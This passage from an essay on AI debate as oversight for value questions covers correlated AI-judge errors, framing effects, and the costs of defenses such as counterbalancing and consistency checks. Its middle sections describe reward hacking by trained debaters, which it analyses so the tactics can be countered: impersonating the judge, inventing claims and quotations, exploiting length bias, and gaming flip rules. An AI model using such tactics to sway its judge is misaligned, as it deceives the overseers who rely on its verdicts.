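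With AI judges, even the reduction in chance error is smaller than it looks, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave 1,133 pairs of responses with known better answers to ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. A panel of *n* judges then carries about as much information as

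n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is 3.5 for this panel. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of a smaller set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones gave more independent information.

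Hossain and colleagues caution that these figures describe how precisely a panel estimates an average and don't predict how often its majority is right. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven, which was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Other studies find little benefit from voting. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best judge beat the panel because redundant votes from weaker judges diluted the best judge's verdicts.

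Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of copies of a single Qwen3 model, so each extra copy added almost nothing. Combining model families did not make errors independent either when all the judges had the same prompt. This is a particular worry for value debates because the prompt contains the question, so judges who all read "Which plan saves more lives?" share its frame. Organizers who can collect ten verdicts would probably do better to spread them over several frames than to collect all ten under one.

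People do not reliably correct a shared bias either. Liu and colleagues examined 194 written explanations from judges of debates in which one side used a manipulative style. Only 13 alluded to a bias, and eight of those 13 judges still sided with the biased debater, about the same proportion as among the other judges.

Still, voting among people has produced some encouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sorted people who had read the same debate about a scientific or technological question into 72 groups of three after the fact, and weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With equal votes, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%. The gain was 19.4 points either way, so it came from the debate, while weighting added two correct groups out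 of 72. AI panels of three or seven members did not improve significantly after the debate under either kind of voting.

In the same data, voting was also less accurate when most judges started from the same mistake. The weighted verdict after the debate was right 86% of the time when most members of a group began with a true belief about the general topic, compared with 44% when most began with a false one.

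Confidence was a useful weight in that experiment because confident people were right more often. Accuracy after the debate was 61% among all judges and 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher out of 100. The hospital debate has no ground truth to justify the extra weight. The most confident judge may have thought hard about both plans or may never have considered the country patients, and weighting votes by confidence would give either judge the same extra influence.

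## Would debaters trained to win get around these rules?

AI debaters may adapt to the four defenses, whereas the options in a survey stay the same when pollsters rotate them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If the reward is the judge's verdict, training reinforces anything that sways the judge, including tricks that exploit the defenses.

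Training for persuasion can change a model quickly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for raising a juror model's belief in guilt. With a juror model that started at 10% belief in guilt, one prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points, while the number of claims it invented went from about one per trial to more than six. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a similar trade-off in a study of 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also lowered factual accuracy.

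These persuaders had no opponent to expose invented facts, as a debater would. But an opponent can't refute a true statement just because it is well framed. Wei and colleagues found that the juror's belief also rose more when the prosecutor used anchoring (setting a reference point for what follows). They classed anchoring as acceptable, so their penalties for misconduct would not discourage it.

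### An experiment in training debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to debate competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in the role of "Alice" and criticized it in the role of "Bob". A weaker Gemini model judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favor, and Bob's was the remainder.

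When Alice was trained without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of Alice's solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. With Bob in the debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers, with no judge, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

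This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, though they may have cut short some valid criticisms. Kenton and colleagues believe that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

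The researchers could tell that the limit worked because every problem had a known answer. In the hospital debate, organizers would see only who won. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, and they leave such questions to future work. Carro and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to train with debate should evaluate it on moral questions too.

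### Profiting from a flip

Counterbalancing is fairly hard to exploit, because a debater cannot change how often it speaks last. Training could still teach both sides to save their best point for the final speech, when nobody can answer it. Counterbalancing would let each side do this equally often, but the judge would still decide on untested arguments. Organizers could ban new arguments from the final speech or have both sides write their final speeches at the same time.

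A consistency check is easier to exploit if a flip voids the verdict. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a voided debate ½. An Even debater with a 30% chance of winning raises its expected score from 0.3 to 0.5 by guaranteeing a flip. It could spend its whole speech on the country patient's 10% chance of survival to try to win under the question about equal chances, even if it loses under the question about total lives. If the organizers asked five questions, winning under one would void the debate even if the debater lost under the other four.

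If the organizers gave both sides zero for a voided debate, both debaters would benefit from a judge whose verdict never changed, and they might achieve this by saying as little as possible about how the two questions differ. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. A model trained only to treat left-wing and right-wing topics in the same tone can succeed by hedging or refusing on both. They multiplied the reward for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a useless answer received no reward, and also trained the model on separate prompts that rewarded helpfulness alone. On their tests, the model's score for balanced treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Debate organizers could also score speeches for substance, but they would need another judge to do so,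 and debaters could learn to exploit that judge as well.

Rewarding debaters by their average result seems better. A debater who wins under one question out of five then gets 0.2, so causing a flip adds no reward beyond that for the verdict it wins. The organizers can still tell the health minister about the flip without letting it decide the reward. Early trials by Kenton and colleagues weakly support avoiding voided debates. Versions that allowed draws did no better than training Alice alone, although a draw over a mathematical solution differs somewhat from a flip.

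Alternatively, the flip could count against the debater whose argument was fragile. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove that a rule of this kind works for a certain class of problems. In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do, but the claim is false. At least one-sixth of all the papers must then fail to support it despite what Alice says. Bob can pick a paper at random from those Alice relies on and has at least a

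(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of finding a false one. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let Bob point out this sensitivity instead, and Alice then loses.

This requires both sides to agree beforehand on how the evidence combines, which in the example is by majority. The hospital debaters disagree about that, because one wants to add up lives and the other doesn't. The rule also places the burden of proof on one side. If the City debater bore it, the Even plan would win whenever the verdict depended on the question. If the Even debater bore it, the City plan would win in those cases.

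### Objecting and nominating

In the reframing round sketched earlier, a debater whose restatement fails the check loses 100 words of rebuttal, but there is no penalty for an unsuccessful objection. A debater trained to win would therefore object to every restatement the opponent makes. Even if the referee wrongly upheld only 10% of objections to fair restatements, the opponent would lose an average of ten words of rebuttal per objection.

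The obvious fix is to charge 100 words for a failed objection. If a word lost by one side is worth as much as a word lost by the other, an objection that succeeds with probability *p* gains

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100 words.

Objecting helps a debater only when *p* is above 50%. A debater who objects to a fair restatement now loses 80 words on average, but one with a valid but debatable complaint may keep quiet. The rule also gives debaters a reason to write objections that sway the referee, so the referee should see only the two texts and a short note identifying the disputed passage.

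Simply instructing debaters to accept fair restatements probably wouldn't work. In one version of the mathematics experiment, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training but rarely later, and ended up as adversarial as when instructed to attack. With a weakened judge, Bob also made up quotations. Software can catch made-up quotations by searching the opponent's speech for the quoted words, but it can't catch unfair paraphrases as easily.

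Limiting each side to one nominated question stops debaters from crowding the list with copies, but a debater can still try hundreds of wordings and nominate the best. Suppose that wordings of the equal-chances question draw 65% support for the Even plan on average, with a standard deviation of five points, and wordings of the total-lives question draw 35%, with a standard deviation of two points. If the wordings follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations from the average in that debater's favor. The Even debater would find a question that draws 77.5% support for the Even plan, and the City debater would find one that draws 30%. Average support for the Even plan would rise from 50% to 53.75%, and it would win because support varies more with the wording of the equal-chances question.

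The research group Arcadia Alignment has tested the effect of selection alone. In one test, a model wrote many solutions to programming problems, and the researchers kept the one that a weaker judge rated highest out of as many as 20. When they chose from more solutions, the judge was more likely to approve the chosen one, but it was less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect.

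Organizers can limit the search by letting each debater nominate a consideration but not its wording. A neutral person then puts the consideration into a fixed template, such as "Which plan does better on survival in the countryside?" A debater could still search for a favorable consideration, but it would have far fewer options, and its opponent would see its choice.

### Appeals that work under every question

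A debater doesn't need to exploit the rules if it can find a tactic that persuades the judge whatever the question. In the mathematics experiment, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution had a catastrophic flaw. An Even debater could use the same style under either hospital question.

Suppose this adds 20 points to its support each time. The Even plan would rise from 35% to 55% under the question about total lives, and from 65% to 85% under the question about equal chances. Before, the majority verdict flipped between the questions, which alerted the organizers to a problem. Now the Even plan wins both times and passes the consistency check. Counterbalancing wouldn't remove the 20 points either, because the Even debater gains them in whichever position it speaks. The Even plan also averages 70% across the two frames and meets the rule that a plan must win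 in every frame.

If the appeal is only a matter of style, the organizers could have a separate AI system rewrite both speeches in plain prose. They could also measure the style's effect on judges by showing some of them the Even debater's arguments in the emphatic style and the City debater's in the plain one, and showing others the reverse. These methods wouldn't work as well for a moving story about a country patient, because the story may also be part of the argument.

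Another approach is to penalize known tricks. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples, and penalties for misconduct. But penalties can only cover the tricks that are already known. Arcadia Alignment warns that full training may favor habits that sway the judge across many questions. Its own method can't detect such habits because it selects answers to one question at a time.

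An appeal that works on every question should also work on questions with known answers. Organizers could mix factual debates into the training and watch whether the judge's accuracy on them falls. If it does, the debaters have probably found such an appeal. This is one of the few checks on value debates that use a ground truth, but it would fail if the debaters learned to save the appeal for value debates, or if the appeal worked only when the judge was unsure what mattered.

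### Overruling the judge on a few questions

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose AI debate in 2018, later suggested a protocol for handling human errors that organizers cannot locate (*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, 2025). One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. The debate breaks the claim into smaller questions that people answer. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly.

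Bob may therefore overrule some of the answers. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule *R* that marks a question *x* with 1 if Bob may replace the human answer and 0 if not. The rule has to satisfy

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where *x* comes from an agreed distribution of questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors Bob is allowed to introduce.

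For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule 100 answers. He can defeat any argument that depends on only three answers by overruling all three. But if Alice's claim follows from a majority of 201 answers and all of them support it, she still wins by 101 to 100 after Bob overrules 100.

Bob couldn't write out a rule covering every question, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins. For each question, the organizers ask this copy whether to overrule the answer, then reset it so that it can't adapt to the debate. They also test it on a sample of questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too many answers. Irving concedes that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

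The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and training may not produce anything close to perfect play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on a different debate protocol that also rewards honesty in theory, and the models barely learned to play it. This is weak evidence about stronger debaters, but it shows that we can't predict how training will turn out from a proof about ideal players.

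People's error rate depends on which questions they are asked, and debaters may steer toward questions that people seldom encounter. Suppose people answer 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrongly, and a trained pair of debaters reaches only 120 questions, including 60 of those 100. The error rate is 1% on the ordinary questions but 50% on the ones the debaters reach.

If the 1% limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overrule all 100 wrong answers. But he could also use this allowance on 100 of the 120 questions in the debate, which would defeat almost any claim, true or false. If the limit applies to the questions in the debate, Bob can overrule only one of them, so the other wrong answers could help a false claim win. Irving notes that organizers can always observe which questions trained debaters reach, but may not know the ordinary distribution. Either way, they have to assume an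 error rate.

In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how to measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that for some questions, organizers can get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and use them to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. Otherwise, he said, they can raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how high it can go while debates remain useful, not by how often people are wrong.

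Dai also worried that Bob could overrule every question relevant to a given claim and stay within his allowance, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Irving's published reply doesn't address this case.

### Are framing errors rare enough?

Irving's first reply is less helpful for questions about values. A larger team can check the count of patients each plan would save, but its view of how many lives equality is worth isn't necessarily more accurate. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment had expertise and extra time, and the wording still swayed them.

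For speaking order and equivalency frames, organizers can still find a minimum error rate without ground truth. If a judge gives different answers to two equivalent versions of a question, at least one answer is wrong. A true flip rate of *f* therefore means at least *f*/2 of the answers are wrong, averaged over both versions. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, support for the safe program differed by 50 points between the wordings. At least half of the respondents would have flipped if they had judged both versions afresh, so at least a quarter of the answers were wrong.

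That is far above 1%, but researchers designed the problem to produce a large effect, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. Trained debaters, however, have a strong incentive to steer toward questions like the disease problem. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, argued that manipulation can produce mistakes in a predictable direction, while tiredness tends to produce fairly random ones.

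Irving's protocol is meant for errors in unknown places, and he hopes other methods can deal with the known ones. If counterbalancing and a joint neutral description removed most order effects and equivalency frames, Bob's allowance would only need to cover the remaining errors. This combination seems promising for factual questions, and for value questions where two descriptions clearly mean the same thing.

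It doesn't resolve the conflict between total lives and equal chances. Neither answer has to be an error, so it isn't clear what ε would count. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, has outlined a safety argument based on debate. It avoids this difficulty by limiting the system to questions about AI research and excluding value judgments. The institute warns that human judges may have unidentified biases even on those questions.

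Breaking a hard question into easier ones, as debate is supposed to do, helps only up to a point. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They also argue that training AI systems for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. In the hospital debate, the number of survivors is easy to separate out and check, but the value of equality is still as hard to judge, and debaters trained to win would learn to focus there.

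## What would these defenses cost in practice?

Suppose the health service wants to know how much the verdict on its two hospital plans depends on how the debate is set up. Either debater can open. The debaters can count the patients who live or the patients who die. The judge can be asked which plan saves more lives, which gives every patient an equal chance, or which does more for the patients with the worst chances. Two speaking orders, two wordings and three questions make 12 versions of the debate.

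AI systems can write twelve debates cheaply. The main expense is human judges, and the number needed depends more on how small an effect the service wants to detect than on how many versions there are.

### How many judges?

To test whether the question matters, the organizers give each question to a separate group and compare the shares that choose the Even plan, *p*₁ and *p*₂. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they planned for. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the size of each group:

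n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here *p̄* is the average of the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. When both shares are near 50%, this is roughly 3.9/(p₁ − p₂)², so halving the gap between them quadruples the number of judges needed.

| Gap between two groups | Judges per group | Judges in total | Pay at $4.50 each |
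|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points (35% and 65%) | 43 | 86 | $387 |
| 17.2 points | 132 | 264 | $1,188 |
| 8.6 points | 530 | 1,060 | $4,770 |

Rounding 43 up to 45 is sensible because the formula gives slightly low numbers. For shares of 40% and 60%, it gives 97 judges, while a table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 99.

The pay and the two smaller gaps come from Liu and colleagues, who found that manipulative styles in debates about detective stories shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side using them. They defined this shift as half the gap between a side's results when it uses the style and when its opponent does. A side that would get 50% in a plain debate gets about 58.6% in the first case and 41.4% in the second, a gap of 17.2 points. Because this gap is twice as large as the shift, testing two opposing frames against each other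 takes about a quarter as many judges as testing one of them against a neutral version.

The 17-point gap is only a planning figure, because a frame in a value debate may have a larger or smaller effect than a style of argument in a detective story. It may also be too high. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, note that published effects tend to be too large, and prefer to plan from the low end of a single study's confidence interval. For the 8.6-point shift, the low end is 2.9 points, which gives a gap of 5.8 points. Detecting that gap would take 1,166 judges per group and cost about $10,500.

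Some judgments will also be unusable. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 judges, nearly all for reading too fast. At that rate, the service would have to recruit 144 judges per group to end up with 132 usable ones, which would raise the bill from $1,188 to $1,296. The service would save the 50-cent bonus that Liu and colleagues paid for naming the real culprit, since the hospital question has no correct answer.

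### One group of judges for all twelve versions

A full factorial design includes every combination of the settings. Each judge reads one version, but the verdict counts toward the comparisons of order, wording and question. With 396 judges, or 33 per version, the organizers get 132 verdicts for each question and 198 for each order and each wording, at a cost of $1,782. Three separate experiments with 132 judges in every group would need 924 judges and cost $4,158. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends the design as a cheaper way to find out which parts of a therapy help.

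Comparing three questions in pairs takes three tests, each of which could produce a false alarm. If the organizers divide the 5% false-alarm rate by three to compensate, they need 176 judges per question instead of 132, or 528 in total.

The other complication is that judges who read the same debate are responding to the same particular arguments, so their verdicts may resemble each other. Naqvi and colleagues handle such clusters by dividing the number of participants by

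1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and the ICC measures how alike their answers are. With one debate per version, *m* is 33. If the ICC is 0.05, the divisor is 2.6 and the 396 judges are worth only about 152 independent ones. With eleven debates per version and three judges for each, the divisor is 1.1 and the same judges are worth 360. It is much cheaper to have AI systems write 120 more debates than to hire hundreds more people.

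### Leaving out half the versions

A fractional design uses only some of the combinations of question, wording and speaking order. The organizers could halve the number of versions by using only one of the two wordings for each pairing of question and speaking order.

| Question | City debater opens | Even debater opens |
|---|---|---|
| Total lives | Patients who live | Patients who die |
| Equal chances | Patients who die | Patients who live |
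| Worst chances | Patients who live | Patients who die |

Suppose the Even plan gets five points more when its debater opens under the first and third questions, and five points less under the second. The wording could explain this, if talking about deaths adds five points to the Even plan every time. The speaking order could also explain it, if opening helps the Even debater under two of the questions and hurts under the other. That would be an interaction, where the effect of one setting depends on another. An organizer who uses the six versions can't tell these two explanations apart, and so has to assume that interactions are small.

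The six versions are also slightly unbalanced, because two of the three debates that the Even debater opens are worded in terms of deaths. Grömping (2018), in *R Package DoE.base for Factorial Experiments*, calls a design orthogonal if every pair of settings appears equally often. There are four pairs of order and wording and six pairs of order and question, so the number of versions must be a multiple of both four and six. The smallest is twelve, which is the full design. In the six-version design, a five-point effect of wording would look like a 1.7-point effect of speaking order in the plain averages. A regression can correct this, but it needs about an eighth more judges for the same precision.

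Adding a fourth question gives 16 combinations, and the organizers can choose eight that are fully balanced by using the first row's pattern for two questions and the second row's for the other two. Interactions would still be a problem, because NIST's *Three-level, mixed-level and fractional factorial designs* lists limited information about them as a drawback of small designs like this.

Testing only a fraction of the combinations loses less information when there are many settings. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* describes an online test of six changes to how audit results were presented, each either on or off. The researchers used 32 of the 64 combinations. As a result, the effect of any single change could be confused only with an interaction among all five others, which they assumed was negligible.

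The full design is better for the hospital decision. Using only six of the twelve versions saves six AI-written debates but no judges, since the size of each group stays the same. Using half the versions is more useful when an AI judge decides thousands of questions, because it halves the number of verdicts. The organizers could use these six versions for half the questions and the other six for the rest, so that every combination appears somewhere.

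On this budget, even the full design would detect only large interactions between order and wording. Detecting a 17-point difference between the order effects under the two wordings takes more than 1,000 judges, four times as many as detecting a 17-point order effect.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read all twelve versions for far less than $4.50 each, but AI judges share errors, and the analysis has to allow for this. When ten AI judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes. Hossain and colleagues show that treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations, rather than treating each pair as one observation, can change the conclusion of a statistical test. Similarly, a thousand AI verdicts on the hospital plans are still about one question. They may measure precisely how those models respond to it, but people may respond differently.

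AI judges may be more useful for deciding where to spend money on human judges. Liu and colleagues screened their manipulated debates with six AI models, keeping a debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulation and none away from it. The debates they kept also moved people in that direction. They didn't show people the rejected debates, so we don't know how many effective manipulations the screening missed.

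### Reading time, delay and lost questions

A reframing round adds at most 200 words to each transcript, or 30 to 60 seconds of reading per judge at typical speeds of 200 to 400 words a minute. Liu and colleagues paid the equivalent of $18 an hour, so the extra reading would cost between $40 and $80 for 264 judges. The more serious worry is that judges might not benefit. In tests on questions with known answers, Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut debates from three turns to one. In their later mathematics experiment, an extra rebuttal helped only when they had deliberately weakened the judge. Neither experiment tested a restatement of the opponent's case.

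Having one person judge two versions takes about half an hour and costs $9. Having the same person judge all twelve would take three hours and cost $54, and few people would read a twelfth debate about the same two plans as carefully as the first.

Human judging also takes time. Liu and colleagues released their study in stages over 14 days to catch data problems early. If the same judges return after a week to limit carry-over, the study takes at least a week longer.

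Questions that end without a verdict still cost money. If each question costs $1,200 to check and 30% end without a verdict, the service pays about $1,700 per verdict.

When developers collect verdicts to train debaters, testing each question in several versions means covering fewer questions, and filtering can also skew the training data. With 12,000 verdicts, developers can cover 12,000 questions in one version each, 6,000 in both speaking orders, or 1,000 in all twelve versions. Choosing one version at random for each question is often better, because order effects tend to average out over many questions and the debaters practice on a wider range.

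Some training methods already collect repeated verdicts, such as the eight per debate in the mathematics experiment. On a value question, developers could spread those eight over different wordings and questions, and so reward the average result across frames with almost no extra work.

### Checking every debate or a sample

An organizer with thousands of debates doesn't have to check them all to learn how often verdicts flip. For a margin of error of *E* with 95% confidence, Naqvi and colleagues give the sample size as

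n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where *p* is the expected flip rate. The worst case is *p* = 50%, which requires 384 debates for a margin of five points.

Suppose an AI judge has decided 10,000 debates, each in one version. Judging the other eleven versions of every debate would bring the total to 120,000 verdicts. Judging them for a random sample of 384 debates would bring it to 14,224. Judging the original version of those 384 debates a second time, to measure how often verdicts change by chance, would add 384 verdicts.

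Sampling saves less work when the collection is small. With 500 debates, the same margin of error requires a sample of 218, almost half of them. A sample can also miss problems with one kind of question. If 5% of the 10,000 debates are about health care, only about 19 of them will be in the audit, and the margin of error for their flip rate could be more than 20 percentage points. An organizer who cares about health care should sample those debates separately.

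An audit also leaves the unchecked verdicts as they are. If 20% of the sampled verdicts flip, about 1,900 of the 9,616 unaudited ones would probably flip too, and nobody would know which. That may be tolerable in training data, where developers can respond to a high flip rate by changing the judge or the protocol, but not in the hospital decision, where one unchecked verdict could determine which patients live. A reasonable policy is to check every debate that decides something important, audit the rest at random, and check them all if the flip rate exceeds a limit the organizers set beforehand.

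### The four defenses compared

The costs below assume that the organizers start with one verdict on one version of a debate.

| Defense | Bias it targets | Extra runs or turns | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | Order effects, and the average effect of any wordings or questions included | One more verdict to cover both speaking orders, or eleven more for all twelve versions; a new debate for each order if the turns are sequential | Fewer questions judged for the same budget |
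| Reframing round | A judge's neglect of the opponent's frame | Two restatements of up to 100 words, and a referee if a debater objects | Longer transcripts, and a fair restatement may look like a concession |
| Consistency check | Flips caused by order, wording or emphasis, which it detects but does not remove | At least one more verdict, plus a repeat of the original version to measure noise | Undecided questions, and an advantage for judges with fixed views |
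| Aggregation across frames | Dependence on any single frame | At least one verdict per frame, but no more if a consistency check has already collected them | Influence for whoever chooses the frames and the rule |

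## Is a verdict that depends on the frame always a mistake?

A judge who chooses the City plan under one description and the Even plan under another seems to have made at least one mistake. This conclusion rests on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman thought that theorists usually assume the principle without stating it because it is so basic, and in 1986 they called it "normatively indispensable".

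One argument that such a verdict is always a mistake is that the frame doesn't change the outcome. The same patients live and die under the City plan whether a report gives the number of survivors or the number of deaths, so a preference that reverses with the wording can't be about what happens to them. Such preferences also give a government no guidance. Druckman imagines people who support an economic program when told it brings 95% employment and oppose it when told it brings 5% unemployment. Nobody could say whether they support the program, and it would be absurd to suggest they care more about avoiding 5% unemployment than about achieving 95% employment.

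People also seem to accept the requirement. In *Against extensionality* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez notes that participants in framing experiments typically back down when someone points out the effect. But he thinks the requirement is sometimes wrong. Other critics question whether the descriptions in the famous experiments are equivalent.

### What a choice of words reveals

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue for a stricter standard, information equivalence, which also requires that a speaker's choice between the descriptions reveal nothing relevant to the decision. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this standard because listeners learn from a speaker's choice of words as well as from their literal meaning.

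Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* reports an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected.

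A listener can reason backward from this. Suppose someone who can't see the die thinks both kinds are equally likely, and hears that it "came up black three out of six times". The probability that black was the rare color is then

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 70%.

Similarly, a patient who hears a treatment's death rate rather than its survival rate has some reason to suspect that the death rate is high for treatments of that kind.

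Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences alone can change people's evaluations. Students rated a high school basketball player at 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he made 40% of his shots, and at 3.42 if they read that he missed 60%. Other students read one of the two descriptions and only estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read about shots made estimated that a typical player makes 42%, and those who read about misses estimated 49%. The researchers gave each estimate to a new student, who read both descriptions of the player together. These students rated him at 5.50 on average if their estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read about misses. They had all read the same description of the player, so the inference alone created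 the gap. In a second experiment, the wording had less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball.

This is a good defense of people in ordinary conversation, but it mostly fails for a judge listening to a debater. The City debater will talk about survivors whether the City plan's survival rate is unusually good or unusually bad. If it does so 95% of the time in both cases, the calculation gives 0.95/(0.95 + 0.95), or 50%, so the judge learns nothing from the wording and would be mistaken to treat it as a hint.

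The organizers' wording could be a hint, since a health service that asks about deaths may have noticed too many. The organizers can remove the hint by telling judges that they chose the wording at random. They can also state the normal survival rate for such patients, so judges don't have to guess it.

It is uncertain whether the disease problem contains similar hints. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programs and asked them to describe the programs to a committee. Among those who preferred the safe program, 81% described its outcome as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording could suggest a recommendation. But most people described the gamble using both "saved" and "die", which the original problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much such hints matter there. If they do matter, the earlier estimate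 that at least a quarter of the answers to the disease problem were wrong would be too high, because it assumed that both versions gave people the same information.

### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

The psychologist David Mandel has a different objection to the disease problem. He argues that "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200 will be, just as a person who says they have $20 for a taxi may have more. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a 2014 experiment that used a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. When asked how they had understood the number in the safe option, 64% of participants said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most".

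The "at least" reading could make the reversal sensible. Suppose a reader takes "at least 200 saved" to mean any number from 200 to 600, all equally likely. The safe program then saves 400 people on average, and the gamble saves 200. If the reader takes "at least 400 die" to mean 400 to 600 deaths, again all equally likely, the safe program saves only 100 on average, so the gamble is better.

In Mandel's data, the wording affected only the people who read the numbers as minimums (for example, "at least 200"). When the options accounted for all 600 people, by stating that 200 would be saved and 400 would not, the share who read the numbers that way fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

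Other evidence is less favorable to this explanation. In another of Mandel's studies, adding the word "exactly" halved the gap between the wordings from 32 points to 16, but the reduction could easily have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the study in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group instead of 38, and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the safe program when it saved exactly 200 people and 25% when it let exactly 400 die.

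Schwitzgebel and Cushman also reply to Mandel. If "200 saved" means "at least 200", it should mean the same in the second problem a person reads as in the first, so the gap between the wordings should persist. But the gap almost closed among the philosophers they tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would also have expected experts to realize the numbers were exact and to show a smaller effect, which didn't happen.

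The point about second problems isn't conclusive, because carry-over could also have narrowed the gap, and some philosophers may have read the numbers as exact once they had seen both wordings. But together with the replication, it suggests that Mandel's reading explains at most part of the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other interpretation might still make the pattern rational.

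Organizers don't need to settle this dispute. The joint description from the reframing round counts both the survivors and the deaths under each plan, so a judge is unlikely to read either number as "at least" that many. If the judge's verdict still changes when the wording switches between "live" and "die", the organizers have good reason to treat the change as an error and correct it.

### New considerations

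Someone might support a hate group's right to hold a rally while thinking about free speech, then oppose the rally after hearing about the danger to the public. Druckman argues that this doesn't violate invariance. The safety frame adds a reason that the free speech frame left out, so the two frames don't present the same information. The person's opposition to the rally may be a considered preference.

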